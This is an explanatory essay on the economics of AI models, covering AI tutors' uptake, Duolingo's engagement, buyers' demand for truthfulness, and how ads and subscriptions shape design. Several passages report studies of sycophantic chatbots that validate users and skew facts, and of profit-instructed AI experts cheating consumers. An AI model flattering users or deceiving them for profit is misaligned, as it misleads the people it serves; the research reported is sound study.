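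AI companies have found similar results for their own products. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that college students who could use ChatGPT's study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than students using Google Search and YouTube, but there was no clear difference in neuroscience. Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (2026) reports a gain of 0.258 standard deviations in maths after eight weeks with its Guided Learning mode.

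In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial by Google and the maths platform Eedi, 165 British pupils learned at least as much from an AI tutor as from human ones. Human tutors checked every message the AI drafted and approved 76% with almost no changes.

In most of these trials, a teacher or researcher arranged for students to use the assistant. The results show what it can teach, but a buyer also needs to know whether students will use it on their own.

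### When asking for help is optional

Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons, launched an AI tutor in 2023 called Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested the two together for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils who were behind in maths already attended short remedial sessions. The researchers randomly assigned some grades to spend these sessions practising on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo one click away, while the other grades kept their usual teaching and software.

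Almost every pupil (96%) tried Khanmigo, but few made a habit of it. The median pupil messaged it on a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The messages themselves were mostly brief:

| What pupils sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Bare answers to Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
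| Low-effort replies, such as "idk" | 12.6% |
| Off-task messages, such as requests for jokes | 9.3% |

Short answers to Khanmigo's questions don't necessarily indicate boredom, since it asks for short answers. But the lack of messages after mistakes shows that many pupils preferred to carry on without help, even though no chatbot within the program would do the work for them.

In January 2026 Khan Academy made its tutor, Khanmigo, open automatically soon after an exercise loaded, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils messaged it. Oreopoulos and other colleagues tried a more forceful design in the same district, according to Chalkbeat. Their chatbot appeared unprompted, and pupils had to answer correctly before moving on. Pupils with the chatbot worked more slowly but more accurately, and did slightly better on a quiz without AI a week later.

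Younger children used an AI reading tutor even less. *Study: Giving Kids Access to AI Tutors Doesn't Mean They'll Use Them* describes two trials with about 350 elementary pupils, whose schools expected them to complete at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Of those working with the AI on their own, just over 60% in one district and 53% in the other ever logged on. Average use across all pupils was about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other.

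University students can also like a tutoring chatbot but choose not to use it. In *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (2026), Hahn, Falkenberg and colleagues gave students in Göttingen a worked solution to a physics problem, either as a document or through a chatbot that could answer questions about it. Students rated the chatbot easier to use than the lecture script. For a later homework assignment, 46 students could choose between the two formats. Between 62 and 71% used only the document, depending on which material they had studied with earlier, and at most 8% used only the chatbot.

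Those students may have chosen well. Hahn and colleagues had found no clear difference in learning between the two formats, and reading a document is probably quicker than having a conversation. So students may want to learn even when few of them choose an AI tutor.

### Hints or answers

The Turkish trial comes closer to showing whether students prefer hints or answers. The plain chatbot had instructions to tutor students and to follow their requests, so students could get either from it. In the last session, students asked for the answer in 36% of their first messages about a problem, only repeated the question in 26%, and asked for help in 9%. In the same session, students using the tutor, which refused to give answers, most often began with their own attempt (24%), followed by a request for help (22%).

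These students adapted to what the assistant would do for them. A school can therefore get more thoughtful use by removing the easy option, even if few students would give it up on their own. But staff in the Turkish classrooms watched to make sure students didn't open other websites. At home, a student who wants the answer can open another chatbot.

*An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (2026), a small study of high-school students, found that a tutor mode led to more active thinking than a mode that solved the problem, but also to more visible signs of stress. A student rating the two modes at the time could easily prefer the solver.

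ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all offer a mode that guides students through a problem, and all three are easy to leave. Engadget's *Gemini's new Guided Learning mode can quiz students* describes Google's as a toggle in the box where users type. ChatGPT users can also turn study mode off whenever they want, and when it launched in 2025, parents and schools had no way to lock it on. Students might not even need to turn it off to get answers. *TeachLM* (2025) tested the three modes and found that ChatGPT's still gave away answers with little prompting.

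OpenAI and Google don't appear to have published what share of students use their modes or how soon those students switch back. Google's *Our Approach to AI in Learning* (2025) names India as the country that uses Guided Learning most but doesn't give the number of users. In Google's *Powering India's Next Generation with the Science of Learning*, students at a school in Lucknow tried to build their understanding in nearly three out of four conversations. But their teachers had worked the mode into lessons, so this is weak evidence of what the students would choose at home.

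Many students say they want something better than quick answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches study mode for ChatGPT* quotes Drew Bent, who works on education at Anthropic, on students' fears that shortcuts will cause "brain rot". But students with those fears can still turn study mode off the night before a deadline.

*Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) reports usage figures for an assistant for university computer science courses with general, homework and practice modes. Homework mode, designed to withhold direct answers, accounted for 54% of conversations. That share may overstate demand for guidance, because the software detected homework questions and prompted students to change modes. Students used practice mode, which had no such detection, least.

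### Buying for someone else

Parents and schools have a better chance of choosing the tutor because, like an employer choosing a therapy chatbot, they don't face the user's temptation. They also see report cards, and schools are accountable for test results.

Sellers respond to what schools and parents want. In Khan Academy's *Built in the Open*, its founder, Sal Khan, calls better results on school tests "our number one goal". In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he recommends Khanmigo to districts for its strict guardrails and teacher oversight, which few teenagers would find exciting.

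School districts have bought Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in large numbers. Khan Academy told Education Week (2025) that it grew from 45 to more than 380 partner districts in a year, and from about 68,000 to over 700,000 student and teacher users. Students were less enthusiastic. A geometry teacher at an early-adopting school told the Miami Herald that her students found it frustrating, partly because it wouldn't give them the answer. Sal Khan has said that only 15% of students with access use it regularly, according to CallSphere (2026), a company that sells AI agents.

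So institutions do want an assistant that withholds answers, even though many of its intended users have little interest in it. It is less clear how much buyers would pay for that quality. EMARKETER's *Gemini goes to school* reports that schools get basic Gemini features free with Google's education software. A specialised tutor therefore has to be worth both its price and the trouble of adding another product. Google has also offered college students a free year of its paid plan, so their use of Gemini doesn't show that they or their universities would pay for better learning.

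There is even less evidence about parents. CallSphere reports that Khanmigo costs families $4 a month or $44 a year, but there seems to be no good study of which parents buy it, or why. Many families do pay for human teaching. In the Turkish trial, 62% of students had a private tutor, although this was an unusually educated group in which 77% of students had two college-educated parents. A weekly lesson also provides an adult who will notice if the child doesn't turn up.

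### How buyers go wrong

A school can buy a product that did well in a trial but few of its pupils will use, or one that pupils love to open but that teaches them little. Three invented products show how much learning either mistake can lose. Gains are in standard deviations, and pupils who don't use a product properly are assumed to gain nothing.

| Product | Gain for pupils who use it properly | Share who do | Average gain for all pupils |
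|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding AI tutor | 0.30 | 10% | 0.030 |
| Structured practice | 0.10 | 70% | 0.070 |
| Entertaining app | 0.02 | 95% | 0.019 |

Oreopoulos and Low cite research on the "5 percent problem", in which educational software gets its most impressive results from a small minority of heavy users who chose to use it. Buyers will choose the tutor if they look only at results for committed users, or the app if they look at log-ins. Structured practice does more good than the tutor and the app combined.

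Their own trial resembles the middle row. Being in a grade with Khan Academy and Khanmigo raised pupils' maths scores by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and 0.08 in the second year. The licence cost about $15 per pupil, and the schools were already staffing the sessions. Intensive human tutoring raises scores by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations but costs several thousand dollars per pupil, so the district got good value.

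That value probably came from the practice exercises rather than the AI, so the trial doesn't prove that AI tutoring works. Pupils in the trial gained about 0.007 standard deviations per hour of practice. An earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo had found 0.005 on average, and nearly 0.009 in the classrooms that used it most efficiently. Pupils in the trial who mastered more skills improved more, but those who chatted more with Khanmigo did no better once the researchers controlled for skills mastered.

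In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan prefers to "anchor on" a gain of 0.14, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. This is a fair number for a school to consider, because the lower figures include pupils who had already left the remedial sessions. But like those figures, it measures the effect of the whole program, so a district can't use it to determine what Khanmigo adds.

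Buyers can improve their chances by arranging for pupils to use what they buy. In Google's Sierra Leone trial, where teachers built Gemini into lessons, 69% of students met the targets for use. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal conclude from an experiment with Khan Academy in India that the main obstacle is a lack of organised support for sustained use, rather than the technology or the content (*How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, 2026). However, Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial in which human tutors got pupils to use a reading platform more without improving their reading.

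Some schools prefer teachers to AI tutors. One district that is trying to limit screen time told LA School Report that extra help for struggling students "has to come from a human teacher". Such a district may care a great deal about learning and still not buy an AI tutor.

### Duolingo and the daily habit

Duolingo, a language-learning app, has largely solved Khanmigo's problem, since people open it voluntarily and millions pay for it. Duolingo's *Shareholder letter Q4 / FY 2025* (2026) reports 52.7 million daily users and 12.2 million paying subscribers at the end of 2025. Most people still use it for free. Subscribers made up 9% of monthly users, according to Duolingo's *Shareholder letter Q3 2025* (2025).

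Duolingo works hard to bring people back, partly by counting each user's streak, the number of days in a row they have practised. Users who skip a day lose the streak they have built up, which makes it a mild commitment device, and one that people seem to enjoy. Pulse 2.0's *Duolingo daily active users reach 58.7 million* (2026) reports that 84% of current daily users return the next day, and that the company credits part of its recent growth to a "Streak Revival" campaign.

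Regular practice helps people learn a language, so the habit may serve them well. But a learner can maintain a streak by doing the easiest lesson. Duolingo tests hundreds of changes to the app and, according to Pulse 2.0, keeps those that improve retention, learning or revenue. Retention is much quicker to measure than progress in Spanish, so a change that made lessons slightly easier and more addictive could look like a success long before anyone noticed that users were learning less.

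None of the figures above measures learning, and subscribers may be poor judges of it, as the Turkish students were. The subscriptions show that people will pay for a product that promises to teach them and is pleasant to use every day. To show that the product does teach them, someone would have to compare new subscribers' Spanish after a year with that of similar people who wanted to subscribe but had to wait.

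Daily use doesn't automatically bring in more money either. In 2026 Duolingo expected its daily users to keep growing by more than 20% a year, but Pulse 2.0 reports that its quarterly bookings, roughly what customers agreed to pay, had risen by only 8%.

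## Whether buyers want truthfulness and can recognise it

A company can sell honest answers only if people prefer them to more agreeable ones and can tell which kind they are getting. A Duolingo subscriber can check their progress by taking a Spanish test, but someone who asks an assistant whether their business plan is sound may never find out if the answer was honest.

### What people ask for

When people describe their ideal assistant, they mention truthfulness more than any other value. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed short texts in which 1,500 people from 75 countries set out principles for an AI model to follow whatever the task. The question didn't mention truth, yet truthfulness appeared in 49% of the texts. No other value appeared in more than 23%.

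But nobody had to give up a friendlier or cheaper assistant to get a truthful one. The texts also averaged only 40 words, so they mostly show what came to mind first.

People also meant different things by truth. Most simply wrote words such as "factual" or "accurate". Some wanted the AI to present all sides and let them decide, others wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts, and a few wanted unpopular truths without "political correctness". An assistant that reported the medical consensus on a fashionable diet would please people who trust experts but annoy those who distrust them. Admitting uncertainty, which many respondents requested, might be more widely acceptable.

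Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also found that 18% of people objected to an AI that is biased or tries to influence them. That objection could also apply to a candid assistant, because a user may see unwelcome disagreement as an attempt to influence them.

### When accuracy and agreement conflict

Experiments on news give a better idea of how much people want accuracy when it competes with agreement. *The Demand for News* (Chopra, Haaland and Roth, 2024) describes experiments in which about 5,000 Americans who had voted for Biden or Trump learned how the *Boston Herald* had covered an official report. In one experiment, the report estimated that a $15 minimum wage would cost 1.4 million jobs and lift 900,000 people out of poverty. The *Herald* had published one article that cited both figures and another that cited only the job losses. The researchers told each person about one of these articles,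 then offered them a free weekly newsletter of the *Herald*'s economic stories.

A second experiment used articles about a Republican healthcare plan, one of which left out a fact favourable to Republicans. Typically, 18 to 19% of people signed up after learning about balanced coverage. The table shows how one-sided coverage changed that share, in percentage points.

| Voters | Coverage favoured their side | Coverage favoured the other side |
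|---|---|---|
| Biden voters | −2.6 (not significant) | −8.6 |
| Trump voters | +0.5 (not significant) | −5.2 |

Both groups rated the newsletter as less accurate after one-sided coverage, even when it favoured their own side, but this had little effect on whether they signed up. This suggests that readers did not care only about accuracy. They did not seem to want only agreement either, since friendly slant did not attract more of them. Chopra and colleagues estimate that accuracy and agreement matter to readers about equally.

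Signing up for a free newsletter is a small commitment, but it seems to reflect demand. In a separate test, people who signed up for a similar *New York Times* newsletter were willing to pay about 26% more for a subscription to the paper.

The same researchers had earlier tested demand for corrections. In *Do People Demand Fact-Checked News?* (Chopra, Haaland and Roth, 2021), more than 4,000 Biden voters could sign up for a newsletter with three stories about Biden's economic relief plan from MSNBC, a liberal news channel. Half learned that the researchers would check the stories and flag any errors. Other participants received the same offers, but with stories from Fox News, a conservative channel.

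| Newsletter and readers | Signed up without fact-checking | Change with fact-checking (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MSNBC, all | 49.7% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| MSNBC, moderate views | 45.0% | +4.5 |
| MSNBC, strong views | 59.7% | −6.2 |
| Fox News, all | 34.3% | +10.0 |

Demand for checking MSNBC was weak even though 59% of readers expected at least one of the three stories to contain an error and almost everyone trusted the checkers at least somewhat. Fact-checking also shouldn't make a newsletter less useful, since readers can ignore a flag. Some people with strong views apparently preferred not to see their own side corrected, though they welcomed corrections to the other side. Someone who says they want an AI that corrects false beliefs may likewise have other people's beliefs in mind.

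Accuracy should matter more to people asking an assistant practical questions than it did to readers in these news experiments. A wrong tax deadline can cost someone money, whereas knowing the true effect of a minimum wage rarely changes what a reader does the next day. The news results probably apply better to questions about politics or about who was right in an argument, where people enjoy the belief itself.

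Assistants may also be less partisan than many news outlets. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) cites an argument by the *Financial Times*'s data editor that AI models tend to move users towards mainstream consensus and expert judgement. But critics can point out a newspaper's slant because every reader gets the same one, whereas an assistant can slant each answer towards the person who asked without anyone else seeing it.

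### Mistaking agreement for fairness

The newsletter readers knew what the *Herald* had left out because the researchers told them. Without such help, people can easily mistake agreement for fairness. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 participants. Participants considered chatbots unbiased when the chatbots validated their views and highly biased when the chatbots challenged them.

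In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o, most of them about gun control. One group used the ordinary model, one used a version instructed to affirm their views, and one used a version instructed to question those views. A comparison group talked about cats and dogs. Participants were partly right to call the questioning version biased, since both it and the affirming version were instructed to push in one direction, but they didn't seem to notice the affirming version's bias.

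The effects on opinion were small. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the affirming version made attitudes 2.7 percentage points more extreme and raised people's certainty by 4 points. Ordinary GPT-4o didn't make attitudes significantly more extreme.

In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated validation from the facts that came with it. People enjoyed the validation, but it was the one-sided facts that changed their attitudes. A candid assistant might therefore keep much of the appeal by acknowledging the user's view and then giving the facts on both sides. The experiment didn't include that combination, so how much people would enjoy it is unknown.

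One-sidedness is hard to spot because every statement can be true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule, which was that all the numbers were even. Suppose someone guesses that the numbers must rise by two, and a chatbot offers 8, 10 and 12. Checking this example would reveal no error, but it fits both the wrong guess and the right rule, so it doesn't help the person tell them apart. People who saw random examples of the rule discovered it 29.5% of the time, nearly five times as often as those who used an ordinary GPT chatbot.

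People can also be too suspicious. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its correct answers. A company that makes its assistant more accurate may therefore get little credit for improvements on the hardest questions.

Experience with AI may help users recognise slanted advice. Conlon and Schwardmann found that ordinary chatbots brought people with opposite leanings closer together, and did so more for people who used AI at least weekly. They suggest that users learn how slanted the advice usually is and discount it accordingly. But users don't seem to adjust this discount when a chatbot is more slanted than usual. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, nearly all of the convergence disappeared.

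Discounting an assistant's praise protects users from flattery but doesn't reward candour. If people assume that every assistant exaggerates, they will also discount sincere praise from one that doesn't. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some ChatGPT users complained that the chatbot's feedback became meaningless once it would validate any position.

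### How doubt drives out candour

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for second-hand cars to show how such doubt about quality can drive good products out of a market. Suppose buyers would value a month with an assistant they knew to be candid at $20, and with a flattering one at $10. If buyers can't tell the two kinds apart and expect equal numbers of each, they will pay $15 for either. If a candid assistant costs $16 a month to supply, its maker loses a dollar on every sale and leaves the market. Buyers then work out that only flattering assistants remain, and pay $10. People who would have paid $18 for a candid assistant can't buy one, though a company could have supplied it at that price and made a profit.

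In Akerlof's model, buyers are uncertain about quality but not misled. The experiments by Rathje and colleagues suggest a worse case, in which buyers take agreement as a sign of honesty. For example, they might think an assistant that agrees with them has a 70% chance of being candid, and one that disagrees only a 30% chance.

| What buyers believe | Pay for the candid assistant | Pay for the flattering assistant |
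|---|---|---|
| They can tell which is which | $20 | $10 |
| They can't tell | $15 | $15 |
| They mistake agreement for honesty | $13 | $17 |

The argument depends heavily on the cost of $16. If the candid assistant cost $14, it would still be viable when buyers had ordinary doubts, but not when they held the mistaken beliefs in the last row. Candour itself may be cheap, because the independent version of GPT-5.4-mini tested in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* differed from the default only in its written instructions. Accuracy can cost much more, because a company may have to pay for extra computation, better sources and experts to check the results.

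Markets for credence goods don't always collapse. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran an experiment in which consumers had a problem that was equally likely to be big or small. An expert could tell which it was and sell either a costly treatment that fixed both kinds or a cheap one that fixed only small problems. With no rules against cheating, theory predicts that experts will always give the cheap treatment. Yet about 70% of human experts didn't try to cheat anyone, and 66% of consumers were willing to use an expert.

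AI experts instructed to maximise profit cheated, and only 44 to 50% of consumers were willing to use them. Letting consumers verify which treatment they had received didn't make human markets work noticeably better. That makes sense, because someone who doesn't know what was wrong can't tell whether they got the right treatment. Similarly, when an assistant shows its sources, a user can confirm that the sources exist, but not that the assistant picked them fairly.

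### Tests, labels and reviews

If users can't judge candour themselves, someone else could assess assistants and label the candid ones. A trustworthy label could keep candid assistants on the market even if it was sometimes wrong. In the example, suppose a label passes every candid assistant but also 40% of the flattering ones. About 71% of labelled assistants would then be candid, so buyers would pay about $17.10 for one, enough to cover the cost of $16. The price would fall below that cost only if the label passed more than two thirds of the flattering assistants.

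Erlei tested something like a label by letting human experts delegate their decisions to an AI model and choose its goal. When consumers could see the goal, experts who had told the AI to benefit everyone won far more business than selfish ones, and the market worked better than one with only human experts. When the goals were hidden, the gains disappeared. But consumers in the experiment could trust that the stated goal was the real one. There is no similar guarantee that an assistant with a "candid" setting is candid, so a label for real assistants would need outside testing.

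Tests of sycophancy are already useful. In an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, a chatbot's first replies to a standard set of opening messages helped predict its effect on people. The more one-sided the replies on a topic were, the less the chat brought people with opposite leanings together. A reviewer could therefore learn something about a new model's influence on users without recruiting participants.

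Buyers' ability to recognise a truthful model depends heavily on which test they use. The four versions of GPT-5.4-mini all scored between 53 and 54% on a standard knowledge test, but differed greatly in how easily an argumentative user could talk them out of correct answers. A buyer who saw only the knowledge scores would have thought them interchangeable. Sycophancy tests can also rank models differently from one another. The strongly sycophantic version gave in most often on factual questions, but the default version was slightly more likely to praise a piece of work after the user said they liked it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* also found that users' ratings ranked the versions differently from the tests.

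Independent reviewers could read whole conversations instead. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents an eight-item questionnaire that covers, for example, whether the chatbot "showed excessive flattery" or questioned the user's assumptions. Hundreds of people used it to rate other people's conversations with chatbots, and they gave clearly higher sycophancy scores to chatbots instructed to flatter. AI models could also use it to tell the chatbots apart, which would make reviews cheap.

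These readers had an easier task than most users. The chatbots had been instructed either to flatter or to challenge, so the differences were large, and the readers were not the ones being flattered. They tended to like chatbots that seemed excited and dislike ones that seemed eager to please, but had mixed reactions to uncritical agreement. A single score could therefore mislead, because a company could raise it by cutting the fawning and keeping the agreement, which reviewers would catch only if they scored the two separately.

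A label for wellbeing would be harder to get right than one for sycophancy. Testers can see in a transcript whether an assistant agreed with a false claim, but not whether the user slept better or made up with their sister. They would have to score behaviour they expect to help, such as encouraging someone to call a friend, and then check whether it improves users' lives in practice. Companies would also have a reason to train for the score, as with any test that affects sales.

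### Rankings by popular vote

Public leaderboards such as LM Arena rely on users, rather than expert judges, to vote between two replies. Because voters often can't check the facts, style can decide the result. Suppose voters comparing an accurate assistant with a flattering one recognise the more accurate reply in 10% of comparisons and always choose it. In the other 90% they go by style, and 60% of them prefer the flattering assistant. The accurate assistant then wins 46% of the votes. It would win 52% if voters could recognise accuracy 20% of the time, and would break even at about 17%.

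A leaderboard can adjust its rankings for obvious features of style, such as length or formatting. It's harder to adjust for agreement, because agreeing with a user who is right is part of giving a good answer. Accuracy would decide a larger share of the votes if a leaderboard asked people to vote only on subjects they know well, or gave them time and tools to check the replies first, but fewer people would bother to take part.

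### Business buyers

A business has more reason than most individuals to find out how accurate an assistant is, and can do so at a much lower cost for each question it asks. Suppose one assistant makes serious errors in 4% of answers and another in 2%. A person who asks 50 questions a month would expect two errors from the first and one from the second. Even if they noticed every error, the worse assistant would have about a 39% chance of looking at least as good after a month with each. A company that tested both on 1,000 questions with known answers would have less than a 1% chance of being misled this way.

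If each error costs $5, the better assistant saves 10 cents per question. A company that asks 100,000 questions a month would save $10,000 a month and recover the cost of a $2,000 test within a week. The individual would save $5 a month and need more than 30 years to recover the same cost, so paying to find out which assistant is more accurate makes financial sense only for the company.

A company can also negotiate a contract that makes the supplier pay for mistakes. In Erlei's experiment, requiring experts to solve the consumer's problem raised the share of people willing to use an AI expert to about 78%, the same as for a human expert. Experts could still overcharge, so consumers got a treatment that worked, but not always at a fair price.

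A promise to pay for mistakes can reveal which supplier is candid. In the earlier example, suppose a flattering assistant costs $8 to supply. Its maker earns $2 by selling it honestly for $10, or $12 by passing it off as candid for $20. Suppose also that buyers discover a costly error in 20% of cases with the flattering assistant and 2% with the candid one. Promising $60 per discovered error would then cost the pretender an average of $12 per sale, its entire profit, but the candid supplier only $1.20 of its $4 margin. If buyers discovered errors in only 4% of cases with the flattering assistant, the payment would have to exceed $250 to deter the pretender, but the candid supplier couldn't afford to promise more than $200. Guarantees therefore work better for tasks such as processing invoices, where buyers notice mistakes, than for advice on strategy, where they may not.

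These are good reasons to expect businesses to pay for accuracy, but they don't show how much businesses pay for it. A contract typically also covers privacy, technical support and the model's general ability, among other things, so a high price may have little to do with accuracy. To measure how much accuracy adds to the price, someone would have to offer companies two versions of a model that differ only in their audited error rates and see how much more they paid for the more accurate one.

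Businesses don't always want candour, either. An insurer needs its customer-service assistant to describe its policies correctly, because a false promise could cost it money, but it has no such reason to want the assistant to mention that a rival's policy is cheaper. Even when a company buys an assistant for its own staff, managers who compare assistants by satisfaction survey could choose one that praises every draft.

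When businesses pay for accuracy, consumers benefit only partly. AI companies often build their consumer app and their business service on the same model, so better knowledge of tax law, for example, should reach both. But business customers can write their own instructions for the model, while most consumers get the personality the AI company chose. The tests of GPT-5.4-mini showed that instructions can make a model much more likely to give in to a user while hardly changing its knowledge.

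Training a model to be friendlier can make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compared several models before and after such training. On plain questions, the warm versions made 6.8 percentage points more errors. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 12.1 when the user also expressed emotion. The researchers did this training themselves, so the figures may not match any company's product. Still, a bank's careful tests of a model would be a poor guide for consumers using a warmer version of it in an app, particularly when they are upset and wrong.

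## How subscriptions and advertising change what companies build

Most people who use an assistant at home pay nothing for it, so someone else has to cover the cost. Critics of advertising worry that it gives companies a reason to keep people chatting, since each extra message can bring in more revenue, while a subscriber pays the same fee regardless of use. Subscriptions can also give companies a reason to encourage use, because subscribers who rarely use a product may cancel.

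### What an extra message is worth

Suppose each message costs the company 1 cent to answer. One user pays $20 a month, and another pays nothing but sees ads that earn the company 2 cents per message. The table shows what the company has left each month after paying for the answers.

| Messages a month | Subscriber | Ad-funded user |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | $17 | $3 |
| 900 | $11 | $9 |

The same 600 extra messages cost the company $6 if they come from the subscriber and earn it $6 if they come from the ad-funded user. On these numbers, a company that relies on subscriptions should prefer conversations that end after one good reply.

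But subscribers can cancel. If 10% of light users cancel each month, a light user stays for ten months on average and is worth $170. If only 4% of heavy users cancel, a heavy user stays for 25 months and is worth $275, despite bringing in less each month. In this example, heavier use increases profit if it brings monthly cancellations below about 6.5%. Subscriptions can therefore reward engagement too, although ads reward it more. If free users leave at the same rates, heavier use raises an ad-funded user's value from $30 to $225.

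A subscription rewards companies for whatever stops people cancelling, whether or not it is good for them. The most valuable customer would send 300 messages a month and still cancel only 4% of the time, making them worth $425. An assistant could earn that loyalty by solving problems quickly, but so could one whose users grow attached to it without enjoying it more. Gyms also do well from members who rarely turn up.

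Companies can also misread why heavy users cancel less often. The assistant may already suit those users' work, in which case getting light users to chat longer won't make them loyal. If 600 extra messages lowered a light user's cancellation rate only from 10% to 8%, that user's value would fall from $170 to $137.50.

When answers cost less to produce, companies have less reason to limit use. At a tenth of a cent per message, a $20 monthly subscription leaves the company $19.70 if the subscriber sends 300 messages and $19.10 if they send 900. The heavier use is then more profitable if it lowers the cancellation rate from 10% to just under 9.7%.

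### Competing for people's time

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models companies that choose how addictive to make their services. A more addictive service is less worthwhile overall, but each extra minute on it is more tempting. Users foresee this when they decide which services to join, and then divide their time among them. Free services earn more the longer people stay, while paid ones charge a fixed price.

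In Ichihashi and Kim's model, companies that charge a fixed price choose no addictiveness at all, because the extra time users spend earns them nothing and they can charge more for a better service. This result formalizes the case for subscriptions, but Ichihashi and Kim also prove that users can be better off with the free, addictive services.

Take a user with a fixed 1.39 units of time to spend, and suppose that

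value of a service = 12 × (1 − e^(addictiveness − time spent on it))

Solving the model gives these results:

| Market | Value of each service to the user | Price of each | User's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two paid services | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Two free services | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| One paid service | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| One free service | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The two free services compete for the user's time by becoming addictive, which lowers the value of each from 6 to 4. The paid services are better, but each costs 3, which is more than the 2 the user loses to addictiveness with each free service.

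A single free service serves this user best because it already has all of their time and gains nothing by becoming more addictive. This depends on the user's time being fixed. If a single company could draw hours away from sleep or work, it might make its service so addictive that the user barely gained from joining, and a competitor could then make the user better off.

In the model, competition makes services addictive only because people use several at once. If they could join just one, they would pick one that wasn't addictive. AI assistants seem closer to the case where people use several. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which American users of generative AI said they used an average of 2.6 different products.

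The users in the model, however, are unusually clear-sighted. They know how addictive each service will be and stay away if joining isn't worth it, so the free services have to leave them a gain of 8. Naive users would join anyway. Users in the model also pay only once, which leaves out the monthly renewals that made attachment profitable in the earlier calculation. A company that charges a fixed price earns nothing extra from the time people spend, but it may still profit from making them reluctant to leave.

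### Ads that persuade too well

Advertising can also harm people without taking any more of their time. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) studies a platform that mixes entertainment with targeted ads. The ads contain real information about whether a product suits the user, but naive users underestimate how often an ad makes an unsuitable product look good.

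Suppose a product suits 30% of people, and its ad impresses all of them and half of everyone else. The product then suits only 46% of the people its ad impresses. A naive user who thinks ads never mislead will, if impressed, put the chance that it suits them at 100%. If a suitable product is worth $50 and an unsuitable one nothing, that user will pay up to $50 for something worth about $23 on average.

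Sophisticated users suffer too, because extra demand from naive users leads the seller to raise its price for everyone. When the platform can offer several plans, it typically sells sophisticated users a subscription and gives naive users a plan full of ads, which reduces welfare further. Competition helps only partly, because naive users overrate the ads and so don't avoid platforms that show a lot of them. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a tax on digital advertising revenue can help, as can users' experience of disappointing purchases.

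ChatGPT's mix of free and paid plans closely resembles the one in the model, but that doesn't show that its free users are naive. Many may use it too little to justify a subscription or be unable to afford one. Unlike a video feed, an assistant also offers a remedy, because the user can ask it whether the advertised product is any good.

How well the remedy works depends on whose assistant answers. By default ChatGPT can't see the ads shown beside it, according to an OpenAI help page, so the user would have to describe the product. OpenAI also began testing "Sponsored Agents" in September 2026. *Reimagining advertising with AI* explains that someone who clicks an ad can start a conversation with a business-sponsored agent. People who are used to impartial answers from ChatGPT could easily trust the seller's agent more than they would trust a salesperson.

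### How ChatGPT makes money

About 50 million people were paying for ChatGPT in August 2026, according to Sina's Chinese news report *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗？* (2026). That is roughly 5% of its weekly users. The survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that 25.5% of American AI users had a paid subscription. The survey covered every company's products and only the United States, a rich country, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

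OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026. They appear on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month there, but not on the more expensive plans. At the end of August, OpenAI reported that ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). In October it announced larger visual ads, initially for people generating images, and said 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*). Later that month it extended ads to 26 more countries, for a total of 89, and said that over 100,000 advertisers had used them (*ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*).

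A billion dollars a year is still only about 8 cents a month for each weekly user. Many of those users saw no ads, but even if only one in ten did, that would be 83 cents for each user who saw them. The ad-funded user in the calculation brought in $6 a month at 300 messages. If each message costs 1 cent, OpenAI would therefore still lose money on most extra free use. Advertising will directly reward engagement only once a message brings in more than it costs. OpenAI's push for daily users also began without ads, since its "Code Orange" came four months before the first ones.

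OpenAI's usage limits have nevertheless changed roughly as the calculation would suggest. In August it gave free users unlimited text chats (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers*, 2026) but kept limits on voice and image generation (Bonifacic, *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send*, 2026). It later began testing a shared allowance for some paying users, which heavy users may exhaust sooner (Free Press Journal, *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner*). But a text chat is probably much cheaper to provide than the long tasks that heavy subscribers run, so the difference may have more to do with costs than with ads.

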